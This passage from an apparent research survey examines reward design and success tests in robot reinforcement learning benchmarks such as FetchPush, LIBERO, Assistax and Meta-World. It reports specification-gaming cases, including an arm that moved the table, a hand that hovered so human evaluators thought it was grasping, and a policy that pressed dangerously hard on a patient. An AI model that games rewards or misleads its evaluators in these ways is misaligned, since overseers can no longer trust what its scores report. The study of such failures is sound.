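With the distance bonus, the best of the three policies is hovering, which earns 0.9 at every step and never finishes. With the progress bonus, the best policy is retreating and approaching again. Potential-based shaping lowers all three returns by 0.9, so placing the object still has the highest return, by exactly 10.

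One of the oldest recorded reward errors involved a similar progress bonus. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list of exploits, includes a 1998 agent that was rewarded for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but not penalized for riding away from it. The agent learned to ride in circles around the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that no other kind of added reward is guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged, unless the designer knows more about the environment. A distance bonus can still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show that it is.

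The guarantee covers only the best policy, not the policy that an imperfect learner finds in the time available. If a time limit cuts the episode short, the term γ^T Φ(*s*_T) remains, and the robot gains a little by ending near the goal. After 50 steps at γ = 0.99, this gain is about 0.6 times the final potential, and unlike the distance bonus, it doesn't grow with every step. Most importantly, shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, so if the reward for finishing the task is wrong, the shaped reward is wrong in the same way.

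### The arm that moved the table

The default reward for the Fetch collection's push task has no stages to exploit. Farama Foundation's *Push* page describes an arm with its gripper locked shut that has 50 steps, or two seconds, to push a block to a target on a table. The reward is 0 when the block is within 5 cm of the target and −1 otherwise. Episodes never end early, so the robot cannot avoid negative rewards by cutting one short.

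*Specification Gaming Examples* records an arm that solved this task by moving the table instead of the block. The list credits Chopra, who reported it in a 2018 GitHub issue about the first version, FetchPush-v0.

Moving the table could succeed because the reward depends only on the block's distance from the target, which is a fixed point in the simulated world. If the table slides toward the target with the block on top, that distance shrinks just as it would if the gripper pushed the block. The code computed the formula correctly, so the error was in the reward's design. Anchoring the table would also have prevented the problem, so the setup of the robot's surroundings was also flawed.

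The software allowed a stricter reward. According to the Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API* page, the reward function receives the position reached, the desired position and a dictionary of extra information about the simulation. A designer could add the table's displacement to that dictionary and withhold the reward if the table has moved.

The learning method may have made the exploit more likely. The arm trained with hindsight experience replay, which treats the place where the block ended up in a failed attempt as if it had been the goal. This lets a robot learn even when it almost never receives the sparse reward. But if the arm accidentally bumps the table and the block moves with it, the method also relabels that attempt as a success, so the arm can learn that shoving the table moves blocks to goals.

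### Three kilonewtons on a patient's arm

The reward in the table case ignored a side effect completely. A reward can also penalize a side effect too lightly. In Assistax's scratch-itch task, a robot has to scratch a simulated patient's arm. The benchmark's reference reward favors bringing the tool near the target, with further terms for the tool's orientation, speed and contact force and a penalty for effort.

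*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a policy that earned at least 75% of the reference reward on this task but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, about the weight of 300 kilograms. According to the study, which cites an international standard for robots that work beside people, this is enough to cause severe pain. The policy scored poorly on a separate Assistax reward meant to reflect human preferences.

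Like the flailing humanoids, this policy was trained on a reward written by a language model, so the case shows only that a robot that presses this hard can score well on the reference reward. This is probably because the return is a sum over 1,000 steps. A step with a dangerous force would lower the total by only about 0.1% even if it earned nothing, although that step would matter most to a patient.

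The study's own measure for Assistax has the same weakness. It is the fraction of steps on which the tool is at its target and the contact force meets a condition, so a robot could injure the patient on five steps and still score 99.5%. To make a single dangerous step determine the result, the designer could end the episode there or subtract a penalty larger than the total reward the robot can get by scratching.

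### Thresholds and goals met at the start

A success test is a reward function too, even when a paper uses it only for scoring. FetchPush uses one test for both reward and scoring, and the results depend heavily on its 5 cm threshold. Suppose one policy always leaves the block 6 cm from the target, while another puts it exactly on the target in 70% of episodes and leaves it 20 cm away in the rest. Both have an average error of 6 cm, but their success rates are 0% and 70%. In the task's dense version, the reward is the negative distance to the target, so two policies with these errors throughout the episode would score the same.

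FetchPush can also count an episode as a success before the robot moves. According to the Farama Foundation's page, the task places the block at random within 15 cm of the gripper along each axis and at least 10 cm from it in a straight line. It then chooses the target from the same square, and the page mentions no minimum distance between target and block. Given these ranges, the block starts within 5 cm of its target, close enough to count as a success, in about 7% of episodes.

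A robot that never moves would therefore have a success rate of about 7%. This hardly affects strong policies, because one that scores 95% has solved nearly 95% of the episodes that required a push. But a policy that scores 10% may have solved only about 3% of them, so a reader who assumes that doing nothing scores 0% will overestimate weak policies. Nobody appears to have logged this as a fault, and a robot that leaves the block alone when it is already in place has arguably done the right thing.

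The recorded Fetch faults concern how episodes begin. Version 3 fixed a reset that left part of the simulation's internal state unchanged. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gymnasium-robotics* describes this change as a fix for reproducibility. Version 4 fixed starting positions that didn't match the documentation. In earlier versions, the share of episodes that start at the goal may differ from 7%.

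In the same library's changelog, the Farama Foundation notes that Franka Kitchen, where an arm has several household jobs to finish, had wrong values in its list of unfinished jobs until September 2023. A researcher who calculated success from that list would have got a wrong score. The Adroit tasks, for a simulated hand, gained a sparse reward option in January 2023, and the notes for May contain the entry "Resparsify adroit hand envs". The wording suggests that the reward had stopped being sparse in between, but the entry gives no details.

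### Success on any step or at the end

A success test also needs a rule for when it applies. Meta-World's success flag can switch on and off during a 500-step episode, and *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* counts an episode as a success if the flag is on for at least one step. LIBERO is a set of tabletop tasks in which an arm follows instructions written in ordinary language. Under its standard protocol, described in *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* (2025), an episode stops as soon as the simulator reports success, so nothing that happens afterwards can count against the robot.

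Accepting success at any step is right for pressing a button, because the task is complete once the button is pressed, but it is too lenient for placing an object. FetchPush's description requires the robot to keep the block at the target indefinitely. A block that slides across the center of the target at 1 m/s is within 5 cm of the center for a tenth of a second, or two or three steps. It passes a test that accepts success at any step but fails one that checks only the last step.

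Accepting any step also magnifies small errors in the test. Suppose a faulty test wrongly reports success on one step in a thousand, independently at each step. Over 500 steps, the chance of at least one false report is

$$1 - 0.999^{500} \approx 39\%$$

Checking only the last step would give the wrong result 0.1% of the time. Errors in a real simulator tend to cluster, so the true figure would be lower, but the difference would be in the same direction.

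Checking only the last step causes false failures instead. A robot that places the object correctly and then knocks it over while waiting for the episode to finish gets no credit. A designer can avoid both problems by requiring the condition to hold for a set time. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example in its list of terms, a task in which the robot has to hold a cube at a target height for two seconds.

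### Three time limits for one benchmark

Time limits also produce false failures. LIBERO's original paper used the same 600-step limit for all its suites, which are groups of ten tasks, in the tests it ran during training. LeRobot, a widely used software library, sets a separate limit for each suite. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026), a study of how robots can recover from mistakes, reports that LeRobot's limits are only just above the length of the longest training demonstration, and it doubled them for its own tests.

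| LIBERO suite | LeRobot's default limit | Original cap | Doubled limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 280 | 600 | 560 |
| Object | 280 | 600 | 560 |
| Goal | 300 | 600 | 600 |
| Long | 520 | 600 | 1,040 |

On the Long suite, LeRobot's default limit can leave as few as 15 steps to spare. A robot that drops the object, picks it up again and finishes at step 540 fails under this limit and passes under the other two, even though it has done what the instruction asked. The short limit is defensible if speed is part of the task, but the instructions don't mention speed, and the limit penalises robots that use extra steps to recover from a mistake.

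A few wrong results from a success test matter more now that strong policies rarely fail on LIBERO. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026), an audit of faulty contact physics in robot benchmarks, ran one such policy with a limit of 600 steps on every suite. The policy succeeded in 381 of 400 episodes, and 13 of its 19 failures were on the Long suite. If just five of the 19 failures were due to errors in the test or the simulator, that would be more than a quarter of them.

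### Tests that disagree with the instruction

LIBERO's success tests are conditions on the state of the simulator, such as whether an object lies inside a region. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a survey of AI agents in the physical world, records both false passes and false failures. LIBERO's original containment test sometimes gave false passes, and LIBERO-X, a later extension, added a condition to remove them.

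False failures can have much larger effects. The survey describes an audit of LIBERO-PRO, another variant. After the audit's revisions, one method's success rate on a group of tasks rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, moving it from last place to first among the methods compared.

Success tests often check for something the robot had no way of knowing. *Faster and Better?* (2026), a study of methods for speeding up robot models, lists bugs that it found and repaired in two benchmarks. In RoboTwin's shoe task, the instruction is to place the shoe on a mat, but the test also requires the toe to point in a particular direction. In a task about rotating a QR code, the test adds requirements about height above the table and letting go of the object, neither of which the instruction mentions.

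The shoe test may not be at fault, because the demonstrations also show the toe pointing the required way. A policy trained to copy them would learn the direction without being told, while a robot that only reads the instruction would fail about as often as it chose another direction. The test is therefore fair for comparing methods of the same kind but biased when comparing the two kinds. Either the instruction or the test could be changed. *Faster and Better?* changed the test so that it checks only what the instruction requires.

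Such mismatches are common enough to affect overall results. According to the survey, the OpenRUA project examined 413 failed episodes of one strong agent on three benchmarks. It attributed 79 to a requirement that the instruction didn't state and 19 to a test that contradicted the instruction. Together these make up 24% of the agent's recorded failures.

OpenRUA's count covers only failed episodes, so it can't show how many of the agent's successes were also wrong. Researchers have much more reason to investigate a failure than to watch an episode that passed, so the record of false passes is probably less complete than the record of false failures. The survey also cites *No Free Checker*, which points out that benchmarks report the error rates of their success tests far less often than the success rates those tests produce.

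### What sparse rewards prevent

OpenAI released the Fetch tasks in 2018, along with tasks for a robot hand. Its technical report, *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018), gives all of them sparse rewards, and OpenAI's *Ingredients for robotics research* encourages everyone to use the sparse versions because they are "more realistic in robotics applications". This claim is narrower than the common argument that a sparse reward avoids specification errors because it is given only when the task is finished.

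Rewarding only success does prevent the errors that come from partial credit. A robot can't keep collecting reward for hovering or grasping if those steps earn none, and the designer has one condition to check instead of four or five. The arm that held its brick and the soccer robot that vibrated against the ball were both collecting partial credit from shaping rewards.

A sparse reward can still check the wrong condition. The arm that moved the table met the same form of condition that FetchPush's sparse reward checks, and LIBERO's sparse rewards come from the same success tests that have passed misplaced objects. If a benchmark has a dense reward and a separate success test, researchers may notice a fault when the two disagree. They lose that check if the test is also the reward, because training and scoring then share the same errors and the reported success rate can't reveal them.

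Dropping the shaping can also be practical, even though Popov and colleagues' sparse version failed. In another experiment, they started each training episode at a random point along a successful attempt by a trained policy, sometimes with the brick already in the gripper. The arm then learned to stack from the sparse reward alone, in every run, within a million steps. This method needs a demonstrator that can already do the task, but where one exists, the designer can put the effort into a single careful test instead of a series of stages.

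Replacing the hand-written test with a person or a learned model changes the errors without removing them. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated hand that hovered between an object and the camera, which made human evaluators think it was grasping the object. *Specification Gaming Examples* includes a robot whose reward came from a classifier trained on pictures of the finished task. The classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 when the robot moved its arm in a peculiar way without pushing the object to its marker.

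False passes can also affect models trained later. *Discover, Learn, and Reinforce* trains policies with reinforcement learning on LIBERO's sparse rewards, then trains larger models on the trajectories those policies generate. If a policy has learned to pass the test without following the instruction, its trajectories can enter the larger models' training data as examples of how to do the task.

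## Meta-World's two reward functions under one name

Meta-World scores policies by success rate, so changing its shaped rewards changes the training signal but not the criterion for completing a task. In 2021 the developers rewrote the rewards for all 50 tasks, but papers kept reporting results under the same names, such as MT10. Because of the re-runs by McLean and colleagues, this is the best-measured case of a reward change that affected published comparisons.

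### The four task sets

In MT10 and MT50 (MT stands for multi-task), one policy learns 10 tasks or all 50 at once. Its input includes the goal position and a label for the current task, and researchers test it on the tasks it trained on. In ML10 and ML45 (ML stands for meta-learning), the policy trains on 10 or 45 tasks and then has to adapt to five tasks it has never seen, without being given the goal position. Each MT10 task counts for 10 percentage points of the score.

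### One reward edited for every task

The developers made the first set of rewards, now called V1, by writing a reward for one task and editing it for the others. The original reward led the arm through a fixed sequence:

1. Move the open gripper above the object.
2. Lower the gripper.
3. Close the gripper once it is near enough, and remember that this has happened.
4. Raise the gripper high enough to clear any walls.
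5. Move it above the goal.
6. Lower it to the goal.

The rewards for simpler tasks left out the steps those tasks did not need. The reaching task's reward, for example, kept only the reaching part.

McLean and colleagues identify the original task as pick-place in their main text, but as pick-place-wall in their appendix. In pick-place, the arm picks up an object and puts it down at a goal; pick-place-wall adds a wall in the way. The Farama Foundation's *Reward Functions* page also gives pick-place-wall, which is almost certainly right, because the fourth step would be pointless in a task with no wall.

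V1 worked reasonably well on some tasks. On others, according to the same appendix, optimising the reward would never produce a policy with a high success rate, which makes those rewards design errors. Because of the memory in step 3, the same arrangement of arm and object could also earn different rewards depending on whether the gripper had closed earlier, and a network given only the current arrangement cannot predict which.

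### Fuzzy constraints from 0 to 10

For the second set, V2, the developers wrote 50 mostly separate rewards. They wanted PPO to learn each task individually within 20 million steps. They also wanted all the rewards to have similar scales, depend only on the current state, and avoid prescribing movements that the success test did not require.

Each V2 reward combines several "fuzzy" constraints, such as the gripper being near the object or the object being near the goal. A constraint has a value between 0 and 1. It rises slowly while the arm is far from satisfying it and levels off at 1 once it is satisfied. Where two constraints must both hold, the code combines their values *a* and *b* with a formula called the Hamacher product:

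$$H(a,b) = \frac{ab}{a+b-ab}$$

If both constraints are half satisfied, *H* is 0.25 / 0.75, or about 0.33. If the first is fully satisfied, *a* is 1 and *H* equals *b*, so only the unfinished part of the task affects the reward. Where satisfying either of two constraints is enough, the code uses a weighted sum instead. The code then multiplies the result by 10, so the reward is between 0 and 10.

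In theory, the factor of 10 should make no difference, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy for a task. But the developers found that PPO learned significantly better with a maximum of 10 than with a maximum of 1. With the final rewards, PPO reached a success rate of roughly 90% on at least 45 of the 50 tasks.

### How one task can dominate the others

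On pick-place, the V1 reward starts slightly below zero and reaches about 1,200 per step once the arm has succeeded, while V2 gives 10. This might be a nuisance for an algorithm that learns only pick-place, but it is more serious in MT10, where the same network has to learn tasks whose V1 rewards have very different sizes.

Most of the multi-task methods that McLean and colleagues tested build on SAC, which trains a value network to estimate the discounted reward still to come. Suppose pick-place pays 1,200 per step and the other nine tasks pay 10. With γ = 0.99, the correct estimates for an arm that has succeeded and stays there are

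$$\frac{1200}{1-0.99} = 120{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{10}{1-0.99} = 1{,}000$$

If the network's estimate is 10% too low on every task, it is wrong by 12,000 on pick-place and by 100 on each of the others. Training minimises the squared error, which is 144 million for pick-place and 10,000 for each other task. Pick-place therefore accounts for more than 99.9% of the total, although the network's relative error is the same on all ten tasks.

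Each training step changes the network's shared parameters in the direction that reduces this total fastest. That is almost entirely the direction that improves the estimate for pick-place, even if it makes the other nine estimates worse. The policy learns from these estimates, so it gets poor guidance on the other nine tasks.

The policy's objective also weights the tasks unequally. Over a 500-step episode, the maximum return is 600,000 on pick-place and 5,000 on another task. Raising the pick-place return by 1% of its maximum adds 6,000, more than learning the other task perfectly from scratch, yet learning that task would add 10 points to the benchmark score. An ideal learner could still master all ten tasks, because the policy is told which one it is doing. The difference in scale matters when a network of limited size and training time can improve on one task only by getting worse at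 another.

### Three algorithms on both sets of rewards

McLean and colleagues implemented several multi-task algorithms in one code base and trained each on V1 and V2, using the settings from that algorithm's original paper. They used 10 random seeds and tested every policy on 50 episodes per task, one for each goal position. They compared algorithms by interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest, so a few failed or lucky runs have little influence.

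Three of the algorithms have published scores that readers might compare:

- Soft Modularization, from Yang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Soft Modularization*, divides a network into modules and uses a second network to decide how strongly to connect them for each task.
- PaCo, from Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PaCo*, builds each task's network as a weighted mixture of a few shared sets of parameters.
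- MOORE, from Hendawy, Peters and D'Eramo (2023), in *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Mixture of Orthogonal Experts*, combines several networks and forces them to represent the situation in different ways.

The table gives their success rates on MT10, in per cent.

| Algorithm | Rewards in its own paper | Published | Re-run on V1 | Re-run on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | V1 | 71.8 | 71.4 | 84.9 |
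| PaCo | V2 | 85.4 | 26.2 | 73.6 |
| MOORE | V2 | 88.7 | 61.4 | 83.2 |

Soft Modularization has the lowest published score of the three, 17 points behind MOORE, but its score is the only one from training on V1. In the re-run, MOORE's lead disappears and Soft Modularization scores highest on both sets of rewards, though its 1.7-point lead over MOORE on V2 is too small to show that it is the better algorithm.

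Moving from V1 to V2 raised Soft Modularization's score by 13.5 points. If its published score rose by the same amount, it would be 85.3, level with PaCo and 3.4 points behind MOORE. By this estimate, the difference in reward version explains about four fifths of the published gap between Soft Modularization and MOORE.

The comparison in the V1 column is not entirely fair, because Yang and colleagues chose Soft Modularization's settings for V1, while the developers of PaCo and MOORE chose their methods' settings for V2. PaCo's collapse on V1 could be partly due to settings that did not suit rewards 120 times larger.

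### Where the mixed ranking came from

McLean and colleagues mistakenly attribute all three published scores to the MOORE paper. That paper, by Hendawy and colleagues, gives Soft Modularization 63.0, not 71.8. The 71.8 comes from Yang and colleagues. Hendawy and colleagues took the 63.0 from Sun and colleagues, who explain in a footnote that they reran the older methods on V2 because earlier results used V1 or fixed goals.

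The PaCo and MOORE papers therefore did not mix the two sets of rewards in these tables. The mixing happens when someone puts the three papers' headline scores side by side, as McLean and colleagues did to illustrate the problem.

On V2, Sun and colleagues measured 63.0 for Soft Modularization and McLean and colleagues measured 84.9, a difference of 22 points, which is larger than the effect of changing the rewards. Some of the difference may be due to the length of training, because in the table of Hendawy and colleagues Soft Modularization was still improving at the end, from 56.6 after 15 million steps to 63.0 after 20 million. The rest probably comes from differences in the code and settings. Hendawy and colleagues copied the 63.0 into their paper as a baseline instead of running the method themselves.

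PaCo's fall to last place is also uncertain. Training on several tasks sometimes makes the error on one of them explode, and that task then dominates the shared parameters, as in the pick-place example. Sun and colleagues saw this even on V2. They responded by leaving a task out of the update when its error passed a threshold and resetting its mixture weights. PaCo scored 85.4 with both measures and 71.6 without them, with a standard deviation of 25.7 between runs.

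In a separate replication table, McLean and colleagues compare their score of 73.6 for PaCo with a published score of 71.6, not 85.4. The match suggests that they ran PaCo without the two measures. If so, they tested only the reduced version, and the complete version might still equal Soft Modularization on V2.

Later figures put the three algorithms back in their published order. Wizwand's *Multi-task Reinforcement Learning on Meta-World MT10 V2* (2026), a page that collects results from papers, lists MOORE at 86, PaCo at 82.4 and Soft Modularization at 74.4, all dated May 2026. Soft Modularization thus has at least three scores on MT10 with V2 rewards (63.0, 74.4 and 84.9). Using the same reward version removes one cause of unfair comparison, but it does not establish which of these algorithms is best.

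### Fifty tasks

On MT50, the re-run again removed most of MOORE's published advantage.

| Algorithm | Published | Re-run on V1 | Re-run on V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft Modularization | 61.0 | 60.6 | 65.8 |
| PaCo | 57.3 | 18.6 | 58.4 |
| MOORE | 72.9 | 61.2 | 65.3 |

MOORE and Soft Modularization score within a point of each other on both sets of rewards, but the replication table in the same paper lists MOORE's V2 score as 72.0, not 65.3. With the higher figure, MOORE would lead by about 6 points, so it is unclear from the paper which algorithm is better on 50 tasks.

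The change of rewards affected the algorithms unevenly. From V1 to V2, PaCo gained 40 points on MT50, while Soft Modularization gained 5 and MOORE 4. Soft Modularization is partly protected from the change because Yang and colleagues weight each task separately when training both the policy and the value network, and give less weight to tasks on which the policy is already confident. This cannot explain the results for MOORE, which gained little on MT50 but 22 points on MT10.

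### Methods that hardly noticed the change

McLean and colleagues tested two standard methods on the meta-learning sets. MAML searches for starting parameters from which a policy can learn a new task in a few updates. RL² gives a policy its history of observations, actions and rewards, from which it must infer the current task. Each method had 10 episodes to adapt to an unseen task before the test.

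On both ML10 and ML45, MAML with V1, MAML with V2 and RL² with V2 performed about equally well, with no statistically significant differences between them. RL² with V1 did clearly worse.

McLean and colleagues attribute MAML's stability to how it estimates future reward. Their version uses a linear formula and directly calculates the best weights for the latest episodes at each update. This fits a value of 120,000 as easily as 1,000, whereas a network trained by gradient descent has to approach 120,000 through many small steps, with huge errors along the way. RL² used the same kind of formula, but its policy also received the raw reward as an input. With V1, that input could reach 1,200 while the arm's coordinates, in metres, stayed around 1 or below, and inputs of such different sizes make a network hard to train.

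The explanation is plausible, but they did not test it. They could have done so by giving MAML a value network trained by gradient descent or by rescaling the reward that RL² receives. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives another reason to want similar reward scales in meta-learning. The size of the reward can reveal which task the policy is doing, so the policy could recognise its training tasks by their rewards without learning anything that helps on a new one.

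### Is the scale really to blame?

McLean and colleagues conclude that V2 works better in multi-task learning probably because similar reward scales let the value network estimate future reward more accurately. Part of their evidence is that the value network's training error was much lower with V2. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because making rewards 120 times smaller makes the squared error 14,400 times smaller even if the network's relative accuracy is unchanged.

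V2 changed more than the scale of the rewards. Optimising some V1 rewards did not lead to success, and correcting those rewards would help an algorithm that learned each task separately. Yang and colleagues report an average success rate of 78.5% for separate policies trained on V1's MT10 tasks, while Sun and colleagues report about 95% for separate SAC policies on V2. The training budgets may differ, but these policies shared no parameters, so one task's large rewards could not have harmed learning on another. Some of V2's advantage must come from better rewards for the individual tasks or from other changes to the environments.

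A cleaner test keeps the V1 rewards and corrects for their scale inside the algorithm. *TOPPO*, from May 2026, does this for PPO with a method called PopArt. For each task, PopArt tracks the mean and spread of the values that the network has to predict, and trains the network on

$$\tilde{y}_i = \frac{y_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where *y*ᵢ is the value for task *i*, μᵢ its mean and σᵢ its standard deviation. Multiplying a task's rewards by 120 multiplies all three by 120 and leaves the result unchanged.

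According to Wizwand's *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning on Meta-World MT50 V1 (final-checkpoint)* (2026), adding PopArt to a PPO variant with a more stable value network raised its success rate on MT50 with V1 from 64.3% to 76.5%. On MT10 with V2, where the scales are already similar, the same addition raised it only from 96.2% to 96.8%. This is consistent with unequal scales causing much of the trouble with V1. The comparison is imperfect because the task sets differ in size and a method that already scores 96% has little room to improve.

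### Was the change undocumented?

The Meta-World team announced this change in a message to users, although McLean and colleagues describe the benchmark's history as one of "numerous undocumented changes". The team wrote that it had redesigned the rewards of all 50 tasks. The aim was to let researchers tell whether an algorithm failed because the individual tasks were too hard or because learning many tasks together was too hard. The team also told users to "Re-run your baseline experiments rather than relying on curves from publications".

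The team put V2 in the public code in March without an official launch, and many people were already using it when the announcement came months later. Meta-World had no regular releases at the time, and the team advised users to download the latest code, so a paper could not simply cite a release number.

The names of individual tasks did change, for example from `hammer-v1` to `hammer-v2`, so a paper that reported results by task name identified its rewards. But most multi-task results appear under the names MT10 and MT50, which did not change. Citing the benchmark's paper does not identify the rewards either, because the conference version used V1 and the revision that Yu, Quillen and colleagues put online in 2021 used V2 under the same title.

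Versions of MT10 also differ in ways unrelated to rewards. In the early version, each task had one fixed goal. When Yang and colleagues varied the goals, the success rate of a standard multi-task version of SAC fell from 85.0% to 67.4%. McLean and colleagues write that the current software no longer has separate fixed-goal and varied-goal versions, yet the Farama Foundation's *Benchmark Descriptions* page still describes MT10 as having fixed positions.

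### Keeping both instead of writing a third

In the version of Meta-World that accompanies their paper, McLean and colleagues restored the V1 rewards, kept V2, and let researchers choose between them with the `reward_func_version` setting. They decided against a third set, which might have been better than either but would have produced more scores that nobody could compare with the old ones.

The drawback of this choice is that V1 remains available even though some of its rewards are known not to lead to success. But a researcher who wants to check a 2020 result needs the rewards it used, including their faults. V1 is also a useful test for methods such as *TOPPO* that are meant to handle tasks of unequal scale.

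The new setting does not guarantee that readers will know which rewards a paper used. A task such as `reach-v3` can run with either V1 or V2 rewards. Under the old naming, `reach-v1` at least identified the reward. The Farama Foundation's documentation adds to the confusion because the page that offers V1 also states that all task rewards have the same magnitude.

McLean and colleagues also urge researchers to run their own baselines, as the developers had urged in 2021. The computing time helps explain why many do not. A training run on MT50 took the team about 25 hours on an Nvidia A100 processor, so ten seeds of one algorithm on one set of rewards would take more than ten days on a single machine.

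### Papers since the repair

Some recent work distinguishes the two reward functions. Wizwand lists V1 and V2 results on separate pages. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, from November 2026, uses the corrected rewards and describes how they changed. To handle the scale of the rewards, its value network predicts probabilities for a set of value ranges instead of a single number, so the training error does not grow with the square of the reward.

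Other papers still don't specify the reward version. *GIRL* (2026) cites the 2020 conference paper for MT10, which would imply V1, but its list of ten tasks includes sweeping and assembly, which are not in the standard MT10. *Memory-Efficient Policy Libraries with Low-Rank Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the environment without specifying the rewards. It trains on one task at a time, so unequal reward scales cannot make one task dominate another during training. However, it then adapts the trained policy to other tasks, where a sudden change of scale could matter.

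New rewards have also appeared under the old names. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) rebuilt all 50 tasks in another simulator, replaced the Sawyer arm with a Franka Panda and retuned every reward, but kept the names MT10 and MT50 for its task sets. According to the November 2026 paper, this version also multiplied the dense reward by 0.01.

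Papers that state which reward version they use may still differ in episode length. *Monotonic Transformation Invariant Multi-task Learning* (2025) specifies V1 and uses episodes of 150 steps. *Efficient Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning with Cross-Task Policy Guidance* (2025) specifies V2 and uses 200, because the hand-written policies supplied with Meta-World could not reliably finish eight of the tasks in 150. On the disassembly task, the extra 50 steps alone raised the hand-written policy's success rate from 50% to 91%.

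## How reward choices change which algorithm looks best

Mixing results from Meta-World's two reward functions produced a ranking of three algorithms that McLean and colleagues could not reproduce when they used the same reward function for all three. A ranking can also depend on which of two similar benchmarks a researcher picks, or on which algorithm the designers used while tuning the reward. In some tests, the reward has so little effect that other factors determine the ranking.

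### Two Hoppers that disagree

Gym and the DeepMind Control Suite both have a Hopper task, in which a one-legged robot has to hop forward without falling over. In *Can we hop in general?*, Voelcker, Hussing and Eaton (2024) tested whether algorithms that do well on one version also do well on the other. The two versions differ in three ways.

| | Gym | DeepMind Control Suite |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Four parts and three motors | One more torso link and one more motor |
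| Reward per step | Alive bonus plus forward speed, minus a small effort cost | Between 0 and 1 |
| After a fall | The episode ends | The episode runs on to 1,000 steps, with zero reward while the robot is down |

The Control Suite's hopper task is harder to learn from than Gym's. An untrained hopper in Gym earns reward from the first step and restarts upright after every fall. In the Control Suite, a hopper that falls after 50 steps and can't get up earns nothing for the other 950.

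Voelcker and colleagues ran SAC and two model-based algorithms, MBPO and ALM, with 30 random seeds. Model-based algorithms also learn to predict how the robot will move, and use those predictions in training. On Gym's version of Hopper, MBPO and ALM did as well as SAC or better. On the Control Suite's version, SAC struggled, and MBPO and ALM earned no reward. Learning a model therefore seems to help, or at least do no harm, in the Gym results, but seems to hurt in the Control Suite results.

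Early termination was the obvious possible cause, so the researchers also tested Gym's Hopper without it. SAC and ALM scored about the same, and only MBPO performed poorly. Termination alone can't explain why ALM failed in the Control Suite. The cause could be the reward, the extra joint or some combination, and the experiment didn't separate them.

The choice of algorithms also matters. Voelcker and colleagues tested only algorithms developed on Gym and kept their original settings. Moderate tuning did not fix the failures of MBPO or ALM in the Control Suite. But TD-MPC2, another model-based algorithm, does well on the Control Suite's Hopper. The researchers left it out partly because it might have needed substantial changes to run on Gym. If they had started with algorithms developed in the Control Suite, some of the failures might have been on Gym instead.

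*Stealing That Free Lunch* (2024) extends the comparison to six tasks from each suite. On Gym, MBPO far outperformed SAC even when both used the same networks and settings. MBPO is SAC with extra training on predicted experience, so when it fails in the Control Suite, where SAC works, the extra training is the cause.

The two tasks differ even in their inputs and motors, as Voelcker and colleagues concede, so one could expect different results. But they argue that researchers use a simulated hopper to stand for a wider class of problems, and that a result is poor evidence about that class if it doesn't carry over to the nearest similar task. They contrast this with ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which the ranking of methods has proved stable.

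### Skills that turned into poses

A termination rule can affect a result even when the algorithm never receives the task's reward. DIAYN learns a set of "skills" by rewarding the robot for behaviour that lets a classifier identify which skill it is using. "Diversity Is All You Need", the paper that introduced DIAYN, reports a variety of dynamic movements on Gym's Hopper.

When Voelcker and colleagues repeated the experiment in the Control Suite, almost every skill they showed was a pose. The hopper moved into position within 50 to 100 steps and stayed there for the rest of the episode. Holding a pose is a good solution to DIAYN's objective because a classifier can easily tell fixed poses apart. In Gym, many of these poses would count as a fall and end the episode. The original finding that a robot can discover useful movements without a reward therefore depended partly on Gym's hand-written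 rule for healthy hopping.

### Teaching a model when the episode ends

Termination is awkward for model-based algorithms because they train on imagined steps, and each step needs both a reward and a check for whether the episode is over. Suppose an algorithm's model of Hopper predicts the robot's movements but not the end of the episode. At γ = 0.99, a hopper that lunges forward and falls after 20 steps collects alive bonuses with a discounted value of about 18 in the benchmark itself. In the model, it can keep collecting them forever, for a value of 100, the same as a hopper that never falls. The lunge then scores higher than standing because it also earns reward for speed.

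Older versions of Hopper made this worse because they gave the alive bonus even on the step where the robot falls. Every recorded step therefore includes the bonus, and a model that learns the reward from those steps has no examples without it.

Researchers have called this problem the early-termination dilemma since 2019, and they can deal with it by changing the task or by changing the algorithm. *Heteroscedastic Bayesian Optimisation for Stochastic Model Predictive Control* changed the task when it gave HalfCheetah's tilt more weight so that its planner could solve it. For Hopper, a researcher could drop both the termination rule and the bonus and pay for speed alone. That is easy for a model to predict, but it can reverse a ranking:

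| Policy | Gym's reward | Speed alone, no termination |
|---|---|---|
| Hops at 1.5 m/s for 1,000 steps | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Hops at 3 m/s, falls after 600 steps | 2,400 | 1,800 |

The figures leave out the small penalty for effort. Papers could report either column as results on "Hopper". Neither reward is wrong, but a higher score for a model-based algorithm in the second column does not show that it beats an ordinary algorithm scored in the first.

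*The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) changed the algorithms instead of the task. It extended three published methods, TD-M(PC)², BMPC and BOOM, to predict termination, and used the extension only on the Gym tasks that need it. This keeps the reward comparable across methods. But on those tasks, a poor score could come from either the published method or the termination prediction that another team added to it.

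Papers can test the same method with different code. The paper that introduced MR.Q, a rival algorithm, tested TD-MPC2 with one code base for tasks that terminate and another for tasks that don't. The 2026 paper used one code base for both.

### Rewards tuned to PPO

Designers usually write a robot's reward by trial and error. They train a policy, watch it, add a penalty for whatever looks wrong, and train again. They have mostly used PPO to train humanoids that have to work outside simulation, so the finished rewards penalize the mistakes PPO made, and another algorithm may make different ones.

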